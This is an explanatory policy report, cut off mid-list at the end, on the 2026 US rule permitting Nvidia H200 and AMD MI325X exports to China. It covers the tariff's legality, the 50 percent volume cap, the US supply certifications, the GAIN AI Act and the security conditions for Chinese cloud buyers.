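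The government has received little from the 25 percent tariff. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million. Even if the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have received less than $223 million on those chips. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier estimate of $6.5 billion from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Raising that much would require $26 billion in chip sales.

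Nvidia pays the tariff itself. It told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers and did not expect that to change. It can probably afford this, since its company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75 percent.

### Whether the tariff is an illegal tax on exports

The Export Clause of the US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This was already a problem for the 15 percent revenue share of August 2025, which covered both Nvidia and AMD. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, called that payment effectively an export tax and said it appeared unconstitutional. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described the review in the United States as a way around the same ban, because it lets the government collect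 the money as an import duty.

Whether this works is uncertain. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, found arguments on both sides. The Supreme Court has interpreted the Export Clause broadly. It has struck down taxes on shipping documents for exported goods and on insurance for export shipments, because these were closely tied to exporting. But it has allowed general taxes that also affect exporters, such as a tax on the net income of all corporations.

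In the government's favor, the tariff falls on imports. It could apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and a company that made its chips in the United States would not pay it. However, the exemptions are so broad that the tariff may hardly ever apply to chips for domestic use, and the chips bound for China would not need to enter the country if BIS did not require the test. A court could conclude that the government taxes these chips because they are about to be exported.

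The government could try to defend the charge as a fee for a service, which the Export Clause permits. But a fee has to roughly match the service provided, and inspecting an expensive chip does not cost the government more than inspecting a cheap one. The laboratory, which does the work, charges the exporter separately. CRS found no sign that the administration had argued that the charge is a fee for a service.

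A second problem is that the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its licensing powers, bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Critics can argue that the tariff is such a fee, since Trump announced the sales and the payment together and both measures took effect on the same day. The government can reply that the tariff is due when the chips arrive, not when BIS considers the application. CRS found no court decisions on how far the ban extends.

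The third dispute concerns the law behind the tariff, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorize tariffs, but noted that section 232 does. The president's power to impose tariffs under section 232 is therefore fairly secure, though its use for this tariff is open to question.

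Trump's proclamation relies on a finding by the Commerce Secretary that the United States depends too much on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. A tariff on chips that enter the country only for testing and then leave does little to reduce that dependence. Trump had announced the 25 percent payment two weeks before the Secretary delivered the report with that finding. CRS observed that critics might see the arrangement as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. Supporters can answer that the tariff rewards companies for moving production to the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under section 232.

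The critics' case seems stronger on the arrangement's purpose than on its form. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, which section 232 allows. But BIS could have checked the H200's specifications without requiring every shipment to pass through the United States, and that requirement is hard to explain without the tariff.

A court may never decide the matter, because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, it would no longer owe the tariff, but the government could stop granting licenses, and Nvidia would then lose the sales. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the ban on license fees made the payments illegal, but they asked only for access to company records. CRS was unsure who else would have the legal right to challenge the arrangement and suggested that the arrangement's future may in practice depend on Congress. Congress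 could change either statute, but it could not authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

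## The cap at half of US shipments

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers have received for use in the United States. Outside analysts estimate that this allows exports of about 790,000 to one million H200s. Exporters have to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the sales figures used to calculate the exact limit, but neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes them.

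### Chips or computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expressed the cap in products in the introduction to the January rule, but in total processing performance (TPP) in the operative text, which binds exporters.

| | Introduction | Operative text |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Product shipped | Aggregate TPP |
| Exports | To China and Macau | To China or Macau |
| US shipments | To customers for end use in the United States | To customers in the United States for end use there |
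| Period for US shipments | Not given | From the first commercial US shipment to the license application |
| Limit | 50 percent | 50 percent |

If every unit of a chip has the same TPP, both versions allow the same number of chips. Let *C* be the number exported to China and Macau, *U* the number shipped for US use, and *T* the TPP of one chip. The operative text requires:

*C* × *T* ≤ ½ × *U* × *T*

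*T* cancels out, which leaves *C* ≤ ½ × *U*, the limit in the introduction.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 2 million H200s for use in the United States. At 15,832 per chip, their aggregate TPP is 31.7 billion. The cap would be half of that, 15.8 billion, which is equivalent to 1 million H200s. If Nvidia exported that many to China, China would have a third of the 3 million H200s in the two countries.

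The versions give different limits if a company sells a chip at more than one speed. Suppose US customers bought a million units with a TPP of 12,000, and the company wants to send China faster units with a TPP of 16,000. Counting units would allow 500,000 exports, but counting TPP would allow only 375,000.

This situation may never arise, because BIS identifies a chip by its specifications, so two versions with different speeds would probably be separate products with separate caps. But the requirement to explain any changes to a "model" since its launch implies that a chip can change and remain the same model. BIS did not say how much a chip must change to count as a new product, which would start with no allowance.

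The words "China or Macau" create a smaller ambiguity. An exporter could argue that each destination has its own 50 percent cap, but the argument would probably fail because the introduction adds the two together.

### Old sales keep counting

The cap is based on a running total of US shipments, starting with a chip's first commercial shipment in the United States. For every two H200s that US customers have received since 2024, the cap allows one export to China, even if the owners have since retired those two chips.

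The sales period used to set the cap makes a large difference for an aging chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compiles sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI. By those estimates, combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If BIS had based the cap on that last quarter, and three quarters of those chips had gone to US customers, it would have been below 9,000 chips.

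A running total also never falls, but it can level off, and most analysts expected this one to do so because US customers had moved on to newer chips. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead forecast that the cap would at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter. That would require US sales of 300,000 a quarter, about 13 times the worldwide sales of H100s and H200s at the end of 2025. The forecast is probably much too high because it is based on Nvidia's production in 2024, when the H200 was new.

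BIS also set no annual limit on exports. By the time it opened the Chinese market to the H200, US customers had already bought most of the H200s they were ever likely to buy, so Nvidia could apply to export nearly its entire lifetime allowance at once. An annual cap would have let BIS see how Chinese buyers handled the early shipments before it licensed more.

### A separate cap for each chip

Each chip model has its own cap, so Nvidia cannot use AMD's allowance or transfer unused H200 allowance to another chip. AMD's cap is far smaller than Nvidia's. IFP estimates that AMD could export about 29,600 MI325X chips. AMD did not ship the MI325X in large numbers until mid-2025, about a year after the H200. Nvidia was already selling its more powerful B200 by then, and many customers skipped the MI325X. Microsoft reportedly tested the chip and placed no orders.

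Each product has its own cap, so every additional model BIS licenses raises the total China can buy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calculated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that if BIS licensed every eligible chip, including the H100 and older AMD models, China could buy computing power equal to that of 2.3 million H200s. CNAS considered this unlikely because the government would collect its 25 percent only on the H200 and MI325X.

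Officials also had a limit on the total that they did not put in the rule. Hawkins and King, in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, reported for Bloomberg in March 2026 that President Trump's team had earlier settled on at most one million chips for all of China. That was far fewer than Nvidia had proposed but more than many officials wanted. If only the H200 and MI325X are on offer, the rule's own cap probably allows fewer than a million chips anyway. The overall limit would matter more if BIS began to license H100s.

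The limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, which officials were still discussing at the time, would be much tighter. H200s and MI325Xs would both count toward it, so a Chinese company could not get around it by buying from AMD. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than twice the limit. Twelve buyers would each have to take 75,000 chips to reach 900,000, but a handful of large technology companies had filed most of the applications. A mid-sized data center of about 100 megawatts could be filled with 75,000 H200s.

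### How many chips the cap allows

To estimate the cap, analysts have to infer how many H200s Nvidia has sold and what share of them went to the United States.

CNAS estimated the cap at 850,000 H200s, half of a US total of 1.7 million. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, mainly H100s and H200s, by the end of 2025, and assumed that 2 million of these were H200s because the H200 was not in commercial use until the second quarter of 2024. For the US share, it used an Epoch AI survey of AI supercomputers from early 2025, in which the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power and other countries except China had 11.5 percent. Leaving China out gives a US share of roughly 85 percent.

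CNAS added AMD's worldwide sales, which it estimated were equal to 97,000 H200s in computing power. By total processing performance (TPP), that is about 73,000 MI325X chips, and the cap would be about 31,000.

IFP used the same total for the Hopper generation and assumed that about half were H200s. It put the US share at 75 percent, which gives a cap of 787,500 H200s. For the MI325X, it applied the same share to estimated sales of 79,200. IFP said that sales or the US share could have been higher than it assumed, but thought the two caps together were unlikely to exceed one million chips.

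The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, estimated the cap at about one million H200s. That estimate is probably too high, because CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* counts about 2 million H200s as sales to the United States, whereas CNAS and IFP treat roughly the same number as worldwide sales.

| Estimate | H200s sold | US share | H200 cap | MI325X cap | Combined TPP |
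|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2.0 million | 85% | 850,000 | About 31,000 | 14.1 billion |
| IFP | 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 | 29,600 | 13.1 billion |
| CFR | 2.0 million (US only) | – | 1,000,000 | Not estimated | 15.8 billion (H200 only) |

CNAS's estimate of the US share seems better supported than IFP's. Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China before the rule, so the calculation should leave out China's computing power. Smuggling would lower the true US share somewhat.

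The larger uncertainty is how many of the 4.3 million chips were H200s. CNAS's method would give a cap of about 730,000 if 40 percent were H200s, and about 1.1 million if 60 percent were. The similarity of the published estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because CNAS and IFP both relied on Epoch AI's data, and IAPS took its figure of 900,000 from CNAS.

### How BIS adds up several licenses

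BIS did not explain how the cap works when an exporter has more than one application. The exporter must show that the computing power "exported" to China "will be" within the limit. The word "exported" excludes chips that are licensed but not yet shipped, but "will be" refers to future shipments.

Suppose the cap is 850,000 chips and Nvidia files three applications for 400,000 each before shipping any. Each application is within the cap, but together they total 1.2 million. If BIS counted only past exports and the application under review, it could approve all three. Nvidia still could not ship all the chips, because its statement that exports would stay within half of US shipments would then be false.

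If BIS instead counted the chips it had already approved, it would reject the third application. This is safer, but an unused license would take up part of the cap that another buyer could have used.

The licensing record suggests that BIS may have counted approved chips toward the cap. By May 2026, it had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNAS's estimates of the two caps total about 881,000 chips. Hardly any of the approved chips had shipped, so counting only past exports would have let BIS approve far more. But the match could be a coincidence, because CNAS's estimate is rough and officials were also considering limits of their own.

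BIS does not require exporters to update the ratio after approval. This is not a problem for a single license, because the US total can only rise, so an export within the cap on the application date will stay within it. But several open licenses that rely on the same allowance could together exceed the cap. BIS knows the quantity on every license and wrote that it would "routinely confirm" what exporters certify, so it could easily track the combined total, but it did not commit to doing so.

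It is also unclear whose exports count. The operative text refers to all exports of the chip, not just the applicant's. If Nvidia and a server manufacturer both exported H200s, a literal reading would combine their shipments. Neither company would normally know the other's figures, so only BIS could calculate the total.

### Chips that American companies use abroad

An H200 that an American cloud company buys for a data center in Ireland does not raise the cap, because the chip is not for use in the United States. The buyer's nationality makes no difference, so a chip that a foreign company installs in Texas should raise the cap.

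Cloud computing makes it harder to decide which chips are for US end use, since a chip in Ireland can serve a user in Ohio. IFP suggests that chips abroad may count as being for US end use if people in the United States use them remotely. IFP was discussing the condition that protects US supply, but the cap uses nearly the same words. If BIS accepted the argument for the cap, exporters could add some overseas chips to the US total, and China's allowance would rise by half that amount.

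The opposite case, in which a company in Singapore rents an H200 in Virginia, is also unsettled. BIS did not specify whether the chip's location or the user's location determines the place of end use. An exporter has an incentive to count chips in Virginia by their location and chips in Ireland by their users' location, because that would give it the largest possible US total.

Exporters may not know where all their chips are. A cloud company with data centers on several continents can move equipment between them, and a server manufacturer may resell chips to customers the chipmaker never deals with. BIS asks for "evidence" of the ratio without specifying whether invoices are enough or whether the exporter must trace the chips to a building.

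The forms are also slightly inconsistent. BIS asks exporters to report only the units shipped to commercial customers, but exporters include all customers in the United States when they calculate the ratio. Sales to a government laboratory could therefore raise the cap without appearing in the reported number of units.

### The case that the cap is too high

Critics argue that the cap would let China buy more computing power than it can produce. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of what the cap allows. It averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs because high-bandwidth memory was scarce, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. CFR calculated that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent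 over domestic chips alone. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* also estimated an increase of more than 250 percent.

These comparisons depend on how many chips China can make. The IAPS memo cites a range equivalent to between 227,400 and 606,400 Hopper chips a year. 900,000 H200s would equal about four years of Chinese output at the low end of that range and about a year and a half at the high end, which would still be a large addition.

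Comparisons with American companies are less reliable. CNAS wrote in January 2026 that the cap would allow China nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. IFP put OpenAI's total at about 2 million H200-equivalents, more than twice the cap. IAPS estimated that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

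Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, at least twice what the cap allows. The cap would have blocked most of those orders if Beijing had let the chips in, so some critics are wrong to suggest that it hardly constrains sales. It still allows enough chips to worry people who do not want China to have them.

The government can also raise the cap or approve exports above it. CNAS called the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". An application that exceeds the cap loses its case-by-case review, but BIS can still grant it as an exception without changing the rule.

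### The case that the cap preserves a US lead

The cap requires that US customers have received at least two H200s for every one Nvidia exports to China, which serves BIS's stated aim of keeping China's computing behind America's. US customers can also buy Nvidia's newer chips. When the licensing figures became public in November 2026, Nvidia defended the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

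The ratio covers only American chips, and whatever Huawei produces adds to China's supply. But the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so even the full allowance would leave China well behind. Critics reply that China would be further behind without the exports. The size of the American lead also matters little for a military use that needs only a few thousand chips.

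The cap also fits poorly with the argument that the sales keep China on American technology, which calls for selling China as many chips as it wants. If Chinese companies want 2 million or more chips and can buy fewer than 1 million, they still have a strong reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips. A lower cap would better protect the US lead but leave Huawei more customers.

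The defenders' argument gets stronger over time as long as the list of eligible chips stays the same. CNAS, which opposes the sales, acknowledges that the American lead would widen if US computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China remained fixed. At that rate, a full allowance equal to 9 percent of US computing power today would equal 3 percent in a year and 1 percent in two years.

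Critics expect the list to grow. CFR warned that if BIS applied the same formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them. China would then install over 1,000 percent more computing power that year than if it relied on Chinese chips. IAPS pointed out that no law prevents BIS from making such a change.

How much of its lead the United States would keep depends mostly on how long China has to wait for each generation of chips. Suppose that US computing power triples every year and that BIS always lets China buy half of what the United States had two years earlier. China's purchases would then equal about 6 percent of current US computing power. With a one-year wait, they would equal about 17 percent. Cutting the cap from 50 to 25 percent would halve those figures, while an extra year's wait would reduce them by two thirds. BIS fixed the percentage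 in the rule but set no minimum age for a chip and no schedule for admitting newer ones.

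## Proof that US customers will not go short

Paragraph (dd)(1)(ii) of the January rule requires the exporter to make two promises about US supply. The exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if this would delay an American one. It also promises that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise have made similar or more advanced chips for US users. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The exporter has to supply "necessary supporting data", but BIS did not list which data.

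### The promise not to delay US orders

The first promise covers orders for every "advanced-node integrated circuit" the exporter sells, not just the chip it wants to export. Under the EAR, this category includes processors made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or newer. Examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and recent gaming graphics cards, and AMD's current PC and server processors. AMD would break the promise if it delayed a shipment of laptop processors to Texas so that it could send MI325X chips to Shanghai.

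This condition protects only customers in the United States who will use the chips there. It covers new orders as well as existing ones, so a US order that arrives after BIS grants the license still comes first.

The exporter may take "normal lead times" into account. A lead time is the wait between an order and its delivery, and BIS did not say what is normal. If every buyer of a new chip waits a year, an exporter can argue that a year is normal and that none of its orders are late. On that reading, the promise protects US customers least when chips are scarcest.

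A company can also avoid delays by accepting only the orders it can fill on time. If Nvidia does this when it has more willing buyers than chips, its order book will show no delays, even though the buyers it turned away are still short of chips.

### What counts as foundry capacity

Nvidia and AMD design chips but do not own chip factories. An H200 needs three main inputs:

1. **The processor.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, makes it on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer.
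2. **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this by stacking memory chips on top of each other.
3. **Advanced packaging.** TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a layer of silicon that connects them, a process it calls CoWoS.

A shortage of any one of them limits the number of finished chips. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, examines all three as possible bottlenecks and concludes that extra demand from China "competes directly with existing customers".

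The second promise mentions only foundry capacity, which covers the three inputs unevenly:

| Input | Main suppliers | Covered by "foundry capacity"? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work done by specialist packaging companies | Arguably at TSMC, probably not elsewhere |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Probably not |

Memory companies mostly make chips of their own design, so the industry does not normally call them foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also easily have written "production capacity" if it had meant every factory involved. An official who wanted a broader reading could still point out that the bureau treats HBM as a type of integrated circuit elsewhere in the rule.

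The gap matters because memory is scarce. An H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's newer B200 has eight stacks of the same generation. The memory in four H200s would be enough for three B200s, which together have about 70 percent more computing power than the four H200s. Nvidia could use memory for China's H200s and make fewer B200s for US customers without diverting any foundry capacity in the usual sense.

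The first promise is harder to avoid when memory or packaging is short, because it covers delays to US orders whatever the cause. If Nvidia delayed an American B200 order by using its memory supply for Chinese orders, it would be in breach. The exporter avoids breaching either promise only if the American buyer never placed an order or the longer wait counts as normal.

The second promise also refers to exports "to China" but not to Macau. This is probably an oversight, since the rest of the rule treats the two alike.

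### Why diversion is hard to prove

To check the second promise, BIS would have to know what a factory would have made without China's orders. Suppose Nvidia orders enough wafers for 100,000 H200s. If TSMC's production lines would otherwise have been idle, the order diverts nothing. If the lines are full, TSMC has to make less of something else. This counts under the promise only if the displaced chips were for US customers, such as Blackwell chips for Virginia rather than phone processors for Germany.

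Nvidia cannot answer this question alone, because the second promise covers any company's chips for US users, while the first covers only the exporter's own products. Nvidia knows its own production plans but not those of AMD, Apple and TSMC's other customers. TSMC knows more, but BIS does not require a statement from it. When TSMC starts work on a wafer, even it may not know which country the chips will end up in.

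Chip companies also reserve manufacturing capacity long in advance. An exporter could reserve some for China from the start and then argue that this capacity was never going to be used for American customers. Under a strict reading, the reservation would count as diversion because another company could have used the capacity. That reading would block most new production for China whenever TSMC is full, while hardly any would be blocked under the exporter's reading. BIS did not say which reading it follows.

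### Chips in stock and new production

Chips that TSMC has already made are much easier to certify. Exporting them uses no more foundry capacity, so the exporter mainly has to show that they aren't needed to fill American orders. This should not be difficult for a chip as old as the H200.

Nvidia had 700,000 H200s available around the time the rule took effect, about a third of what Chinese companies had ordered, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC while China debates*. Nvidia was in talks with TSMC to start new production in the second quarter of 2026 and planned to charge about $27,000 per chip.

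The volume cap would have kept most of those orders from requiring new production. By CNAS and IFP estimates, Nvidia could have nearly filled the cap from stock and needed at most about 150,000 new chips. Similarly, by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's licensing figures for May, BIS had approved about 180,000 more chips than Nvidia's reported stock, and some of those were AMD's.

Selling from stock can still divert foundry capacity later. Nvidia could send its old H200s to China and then order new ones for American customers who still want them. The promise would not cover the new chips because they would not be for export to China.

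In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked*, 2026). One source told the newspaper that Nvidia needed to move on from the uncertainty over China, "especially when there is a supply shortage of the more advanced products" (quoted in All About Industries, *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China*).

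If the report is right, it is the best public evidence that making new H200s for China would have left less capacity for newer chips, since Nvidia can use the same capacity to make Rubin. The evidence is not conclusive, because Nvidia sells Rubin worldwide and the rule protects only US users. But US companies are among the largest buyers, so it is hard to see how Nvidia could have certified large-scale new production for China under a strict reading of the rule.

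### What the companies said about supply

Nvidia has described its supply differently to different audiences. In August 2025, Jensen Huang told investors that "H200s are sold out". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted him in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) as evidence that exports to China would leave Americans with fewer chips. But Nvidia said in a statement, quoted in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, that its worldwide sales "do not deprive US customers of anything".

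The two statements can both be true if Huang meant that cloud companies had rented out all their H200s, rather than that Nvidia had none left to sell. The 700,000 chips that Nvidia reportedly had available a few months later are consistent with this interpretation, but they do not show whether making more chips for China would have reduced the supply of newer ones.

By August 2026 Nvidia acknowledged that it was short of supply. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it forecast that revenue would grow by about 70 percent in its next fiscal year, although customers' forecasts pointed to about 100 percent. If this year's sales are 100, demand next year would be 200 and supply 170, leaving 15 percent of demand unmet. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. When asked which input was scarcest, Huang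 did not pick one and said the "entire supply chain is challenged". Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further.

Nvidia was shipping H200s to China under US licenses during the same period. This did not necessarily break either promise, since the chips could have come from stock. The shipments were also small, worth less than $890 million, or at most about 33,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. On the same call, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would install an additional 2 million of its GPUs over about two years. Buyers on that scale would hardly have noticed any effect of the exports on US supply in 2026.

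Nvidia also had a commercial reason to put newer chips first. TechInsights had suggested that scarcity might let Nvidia raise its prices enough to offset the government's 25 percent, but it did not, and Kress told investors that the H200 shipments lowered the company's profit margin. On November 17, Kress announced that Nvidia would stop shipping licensed Hopper products to China, as reported in Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). After that, the supply condition had little effect on the H200. It would matter more if Chinese buyers offered more than American buyers for a chip that both wanted.

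AMD has much less at stake because its volume cap is only about 30,000 MI325X chips. New production could compete with its other products, since TSMC makes both the MI325X and AMD's main PC and server processors. But that production would be small compared with AMD's processor business, so AMD could more easily avoid delaying American orders.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress considered a stricter way to protect American buyers a few months before the January rule. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

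A company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China would first have had to offer them to US buyers. It would have had to publish the price and quantity and give US buyers at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. Those who did would have had preference over the Chinese customer. The company would then have had to certify that it had no backlog of US requests, expected none to result from the sale, and was not giving foreign buyers better terms.

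| | January rule | GAIN AI Act, September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Protected buyers | Customers in the United States, for use there | "United States persons" |
| Test of a shortage | Exports would delay a US order, allowing for normal lead times | Any backlog of US requests for the same or a comparable chip |
| Factory capacity | No diversion of foundry capacity | No foreseeable reduction in production-line capacity for US persons |
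| First offer to US buyers | Not required | At least 15 business days |
| Application without a certification | Presumption of denial | Mandatory denial |

The January rule and the GAIN AI Act both rely on the exporter's own certification, but the Act would have given American buyers a way to challenge it. BIS would have had to set up an online portal where buyers could see planned sales and ask for the chips. A US startup that requested 2,000 H200s would have known if Nvidia still sold them to Alibaba. Under the January rule, an American customer whose order is late has no way to learn whether a Chinese sale caused the delay.

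The Act's backlog test was also stricter because it applied whether or not the export caused the shortage. Suppose Nvidia had 10,000 unwanted H200s in a warehouse and a waiting list for Blackwell. The January rule would let it certify the H200s, since selling them would not delay a Blackwell order. Under the GAIN AI Act, the waiting list could have blocked the sale if Blackwell counted as "comparable", which the Act did not define. Because supply was so tight in 2026, the Act could have come close to a ban.

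Supporters of the Act argued that chips for China used the same factories, packaging and memory as chips for Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation added that if Nvidia was right that there was no shortage, the Act would not stop it from selling abroad. That is mostly true, but Nvidia would still have had to wait three weeks for each sale and publish its prices for competitors to see.

Opponents worried that the GAIN AI Act would hurt American companies' position abroad. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the Act would restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security. The bill's limits were low enough to include Nvidia's H20. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

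In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the defense bill with the GAIN AI Act in it, as reported in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version did not include the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia. President Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, ten days after announcing the H200 sales.

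The idea returned in the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill on congressional review of chip exports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026. The Commerce Department, rather than the exporter, would have to certify that a license will not reduce the supply of advanced AI chips for US customers, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April. By July, sponsors were expected to get it into the Senate's next defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The company that profits from the sale would no longer make the certification, but Commerce would still need production data from Nvidia and TSMC to know whether it was true.

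## Security procedures at the Chinese buyer

A Chinese company can rent out the computing power of its H200s over a network, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), without moving the chips. Paragraphs (dd)(1)(v) to (viii) of the January rule therefore cover what happens after delivery. The exporter must report how the buyer screens its users, who those users are and how the buyer guards the chips. If the buyer is an IaaS provider, the exporter must also verify limits on who gets the AI models trained on the chips.

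### Why use matters more than possession

A developer training a large AI model can need thousands of chips for weeks or months but does not need to own them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that many companies develop leading AI systems on rented clusters without importing a chip. A Chinese military laboratory that rented 1,000 H200s from a cloud company in Shanghai could train the same model on them as on chips it had bought, and its name would not appear on any shipping document.

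For years, US export rules did not restrict such rentals. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned similarly that a foreign user who runs hosted software on a distant server, but cannot download it, has not received an export.

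The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to cloud services. Its sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

BIS addressed renting without waiting for that law. The January rule does not treat renting as an export, but it requires exporters who want case-by-case review to make promises about renting in their license applications. BIS can require these promises only for chips that still need a license, so the promises do not cover chips that Chinese cloud companies already had.

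Rented chips are also easier to control, because a cloud company, unlike a chip seller, measures each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once. In this case, however, the company with that information and power is Chinese.

### Who does what

The exporter gathers the information and submits it to BIS, while the Chinese buyer does nearly all the actual security work:

| Paragraph | The Chinese buyer | The exporter |
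|---|---|---|
| (v) Know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | Screens users and describes how it does so | Obtains the description and submits it |
| (vi) Remote users | Identifies the customers who will use the chips | Obtains the list and submits it |
| (vii) Limits on cloud companies | Keeps barred parties away from the chips and models, and controls who receives the models | Verifies this, through the buyer if necessary |
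| (viii) Physical security | Guards the chips | Describes the security to BIS |

The exporter makes the certification, so Nvidia or AMD is responsible for statements about buildings and customers in China that it may never have seen. It could write the security duties into its sales contract, though the January rule does not require this.

BIS seems to have underestimated the work involved. It estimated that the 100 or so additional applications a year would require 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. By contrast, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected licenses only for exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

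### Screening and physical security

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company identifies a customer and its owners, then compares their names with lists of forbidden parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures in its introduction to the January rule, but the operative text requires only a description of procedures "to prevent remote access" by barred parties. BIS did not specify what documents a customer must show, how far up a chain of owners the company must look, or how often it must repeat the check.

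An exporter that submitted an honest description of weak procedures would arguably comply with paragraph (v). BIS could still refuse the license, so the quality of the procedures matters mainly when officials review the application. The rule specifies who must not have access but lets the buyer choose how to prevent it. Brian Mast, the House committee chairman, overstated how specific the rule is when he told colleagues that it had "very specific controls in it to ensure no remote access" by certain users, as Nextgov reported.

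Even a careful check works less well against customers who hide their identity. A military institute could rent chips through a new company that appears on no list. To detect this, the cloud company might have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of work across many accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such monitoring mostly affects lawful customers, including researchers and startups. It also concludes that the H200 conditions would be hard for US officials to audit once the chips are in China.

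The exporter must describe "the physical security for the ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, but BIS set no minimum standard. Guards, locks, cameras and regular inventories would help prevent theft, but they would do little to stop the buyer from moving its own chips, because the buyer employs the guards.

BIS also did not specify whose security the exporter must describe when the buyer keeps its servers in another company's data center, which is common. The exporter should describe the security of the building where the chips are, since a description of the buyer's own offices would be useless.

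### The limits on cloud companies

The law firm Fenwick interpreted the January rule as designed to increase exports to cloud companies in China and Macau, in Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). If so, paragraph (vii) applies to many of the most important buyers. When the ultimate consignee or end user rents out computing power, the exporter must verify three commitments:

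1. Military users and other barred parties will not get access to the chips.
2. Nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS".
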